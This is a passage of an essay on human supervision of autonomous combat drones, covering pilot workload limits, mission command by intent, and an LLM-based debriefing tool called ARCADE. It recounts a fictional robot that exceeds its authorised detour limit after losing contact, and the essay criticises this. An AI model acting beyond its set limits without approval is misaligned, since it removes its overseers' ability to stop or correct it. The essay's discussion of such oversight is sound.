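Neither kind of revision is likely to help a pilot decide whether to override a drone. Search considers the directive the wrong place for such detail, and a yearly review would be too slow to keep up with software updates. Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes of CCA flying operations manuals, which would suit it better. Search has reviewed them and reports that there is still no guidance for judging whether a surprising agent is "smart or broken". Search's essay does not mention a workload limit or a maximum number of drones in the drafts.

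### Engineering standards and a possible limit

Military human-engineering standards are more exact, but they mostly cover equipment. The US standard MIL-STD-1472 gives numerical criteria for features such as the size and spacing of controls. A companion standard, MIL-STD-46855, calls for analysis of operators' workload during design. Neither sets a number of drones per pilot. A fixed number would make little sense in a general standard because drones differ so much in how often pilots must intervene.

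A programme could still set its own limit. One common method compares the time that tasks require with the time available:

time load = time required ÷ time available.

Suppose that in each five-minute period of a mission, flying takes 120 seconds, the radio takes 30 and each drone takes 30. With four drones the load is 270 ÷ 300, or 90%. With eight it is 390 ÷ 300, or 130%, which is more than the pilot has time for. A contract might require a load below 70% in every phase of a mission, to leave the pilot time for surprises. In the queueing example with ground robots, when the operator was busy 80% of the time, vehicles already waited longer than a typical interaction lasted.

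Such a limit would be easy to test in a simulator, but it would miss short peaks and differences in mental effort. The programme would so need a second requirement based on performance, such as the share of planted errors that pilots catch at the highest permitted load.

### Command by intent

Allied doctrine offers a different way to reduce workload, by having leaders give fewer orders. NATO, Britain and Australia all teach mission command, in which a leader explains a task's purpose and limits and lets subordinates decide how to do it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) compares how Western forces define it. The NATO, British and Australian definitions all include mutual trust and shared understanding. Australian doctrine adds competence, verification and the acceptance of risk, and states that mission command is impossible without a clear statement of the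 commander's intent.

These principles describe good relations between people, and none of them is a quantity. They also don't apply neatly to machines. In Australian doctrine, mutual trust comes from shared confidence across an organisation, but a drone can't return a commander's confidence.

Hepworth and colleagues want to extend mission command to machines. The commander would set the goal and the limits, and the machine would act within them. They call this "meaningful human command" and contrast it with meaningful human control, a popular standard in debates on autonomous weapons. Meaningful human control is usually defined as requiring operators with enough training, clear information, and the means and time to intervene, as well as a predictable and reliable system and a clear chain of accountability. Hepworth and colleagues object that constant supervision loses the speed of autonomy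 and depends on radio links that an enemy can jam.

They illustrate the idea with a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the robot to put concealment before speed. If a detour would add more than 5% to the journey, the robot must report back with a recommendation. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The robot sends its request, but the message does not get through, so the robot takes the detour without an answer. The commander approves the decision afterwards.

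The 5% rule is the best part of the scheme because it gives the machine freedom while leaving a busy commander only one number to think about. A pilot could set similar limits for a drone, such as a maximum distance from the formation or a minimum fuel reserve, and get an alert only when the drone predicted it would cross one.

In the story, the robot broke its orders at the one moment when nobody could stop it, and the commander agreed only because it happened to guess well. That may be acceptable for an ambulance, but in a weapon it would conflict with Directive 3000.09, which requires a system that can't complete an engagement within its constraints to stop or ask an operator. Commanders would need to specify which limits a machine may break when it loses contact.

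Command by intent also moves some of the workload instead of removing it. During a firefight, the fictional commander weighs the trade-offs between three routes in journey time, exposure, energy use and chance of mechanical failure before giving the order. A fighter pilot would have to do most of this before take-off. If the situation then changed completely, the pilot would have to restate the intent in the air, which may take longer than giving a simple order.

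Hepworth and colleagues recommend realistic training with the machines so that commanders learn the machines' limitations, and they warn against both overtrust and undertrust. They acknowledge that researchers measure shared understanding only from the human side, mostly with questionnaires, and have not defined what it would mean for the machine to understand. Without a measure of the machine's understanding, a commander can't know before the mission whether it has grasped the intent or merely repeated it back.

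| Rule or proposal | What it asks for | Numerical limit on workload |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Understandable interfaces, training, realistic testing and appropriate care | None |
| US human-engineering standards | Design criteria for equipment and analysis of workload | None on drones per pilot |
| NATO, British and Australian mission command | Trust, shared understanding and decisions by subordinates | None in the principles |
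| Search's agent manual | Ratings based on the machine's difficulty and the operator's attention | Possible, but not yet worked out |
| Meaningful human command | Clear intent, limits for the machine and joint training | None, though each mission can limit the machine |

### Questioning the drone after the flight

A pilot may have no time in the air to find out why a drone did something odd. There is more time on the ground, where fighter pilots already rely on long debriefings to work out why a mission went as it did. Penney recommended debriefing tools for CCAs in 2022. MIT Lincoln Laboratory is now building one called ARCADE (Autonomous Reconnaissance and Combat Analysis Dialogue Engine) and has delivered a prototype to the Experimental Operations Unit for testing.

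ARCADE takes in the mission plan and flight data and lets pilots ask questions about them in conversation. Jeff Groll, a former fighter pilot on the team, says the aim is for pilots to ask questions as if the drone's pilot were in the room. Pilots could find the answers in the raw data themselves, but a debriefing may raise dozens of questions.

This could correct a pilot's trust in a way that a cockpit warning can't. The pilot should doubt one drone if its sensor is faulty but all four if their shared software is flawed, and the two problems could look identical in flight.

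Program lead Andrew Heier acknowledges that ARCADE, like other tools that use a language model to generate explanations, has problems with hallucination and bias, and says the team has made advances in dealing with them. A pilot who believes a false explanation could carry that mistake into the next sortie. Answers should therefore link to the recorded data, such as the track the drone held at that moment, so that pilots can check the important ones.

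Pilots also tend to ask about what they noticed, so if a drone and the pilot both miss a target, nobody will ask why. A debriefing tool could reduce these omission errors by flagging such events automatically, for example by listing every object that one drone detected and another should have detected but did not.

Researchers could test whether ARCADE improves calibration by giving two groups of pilots recordings of the same flights, some with known faults planted in them, and letting only one group use the tool. Each pilot would then predict how the drones would behave in ten new situations, some similar to those where the faults occurred and some not. If the tool works, its users should expect failure in the similar situations and not in the others.
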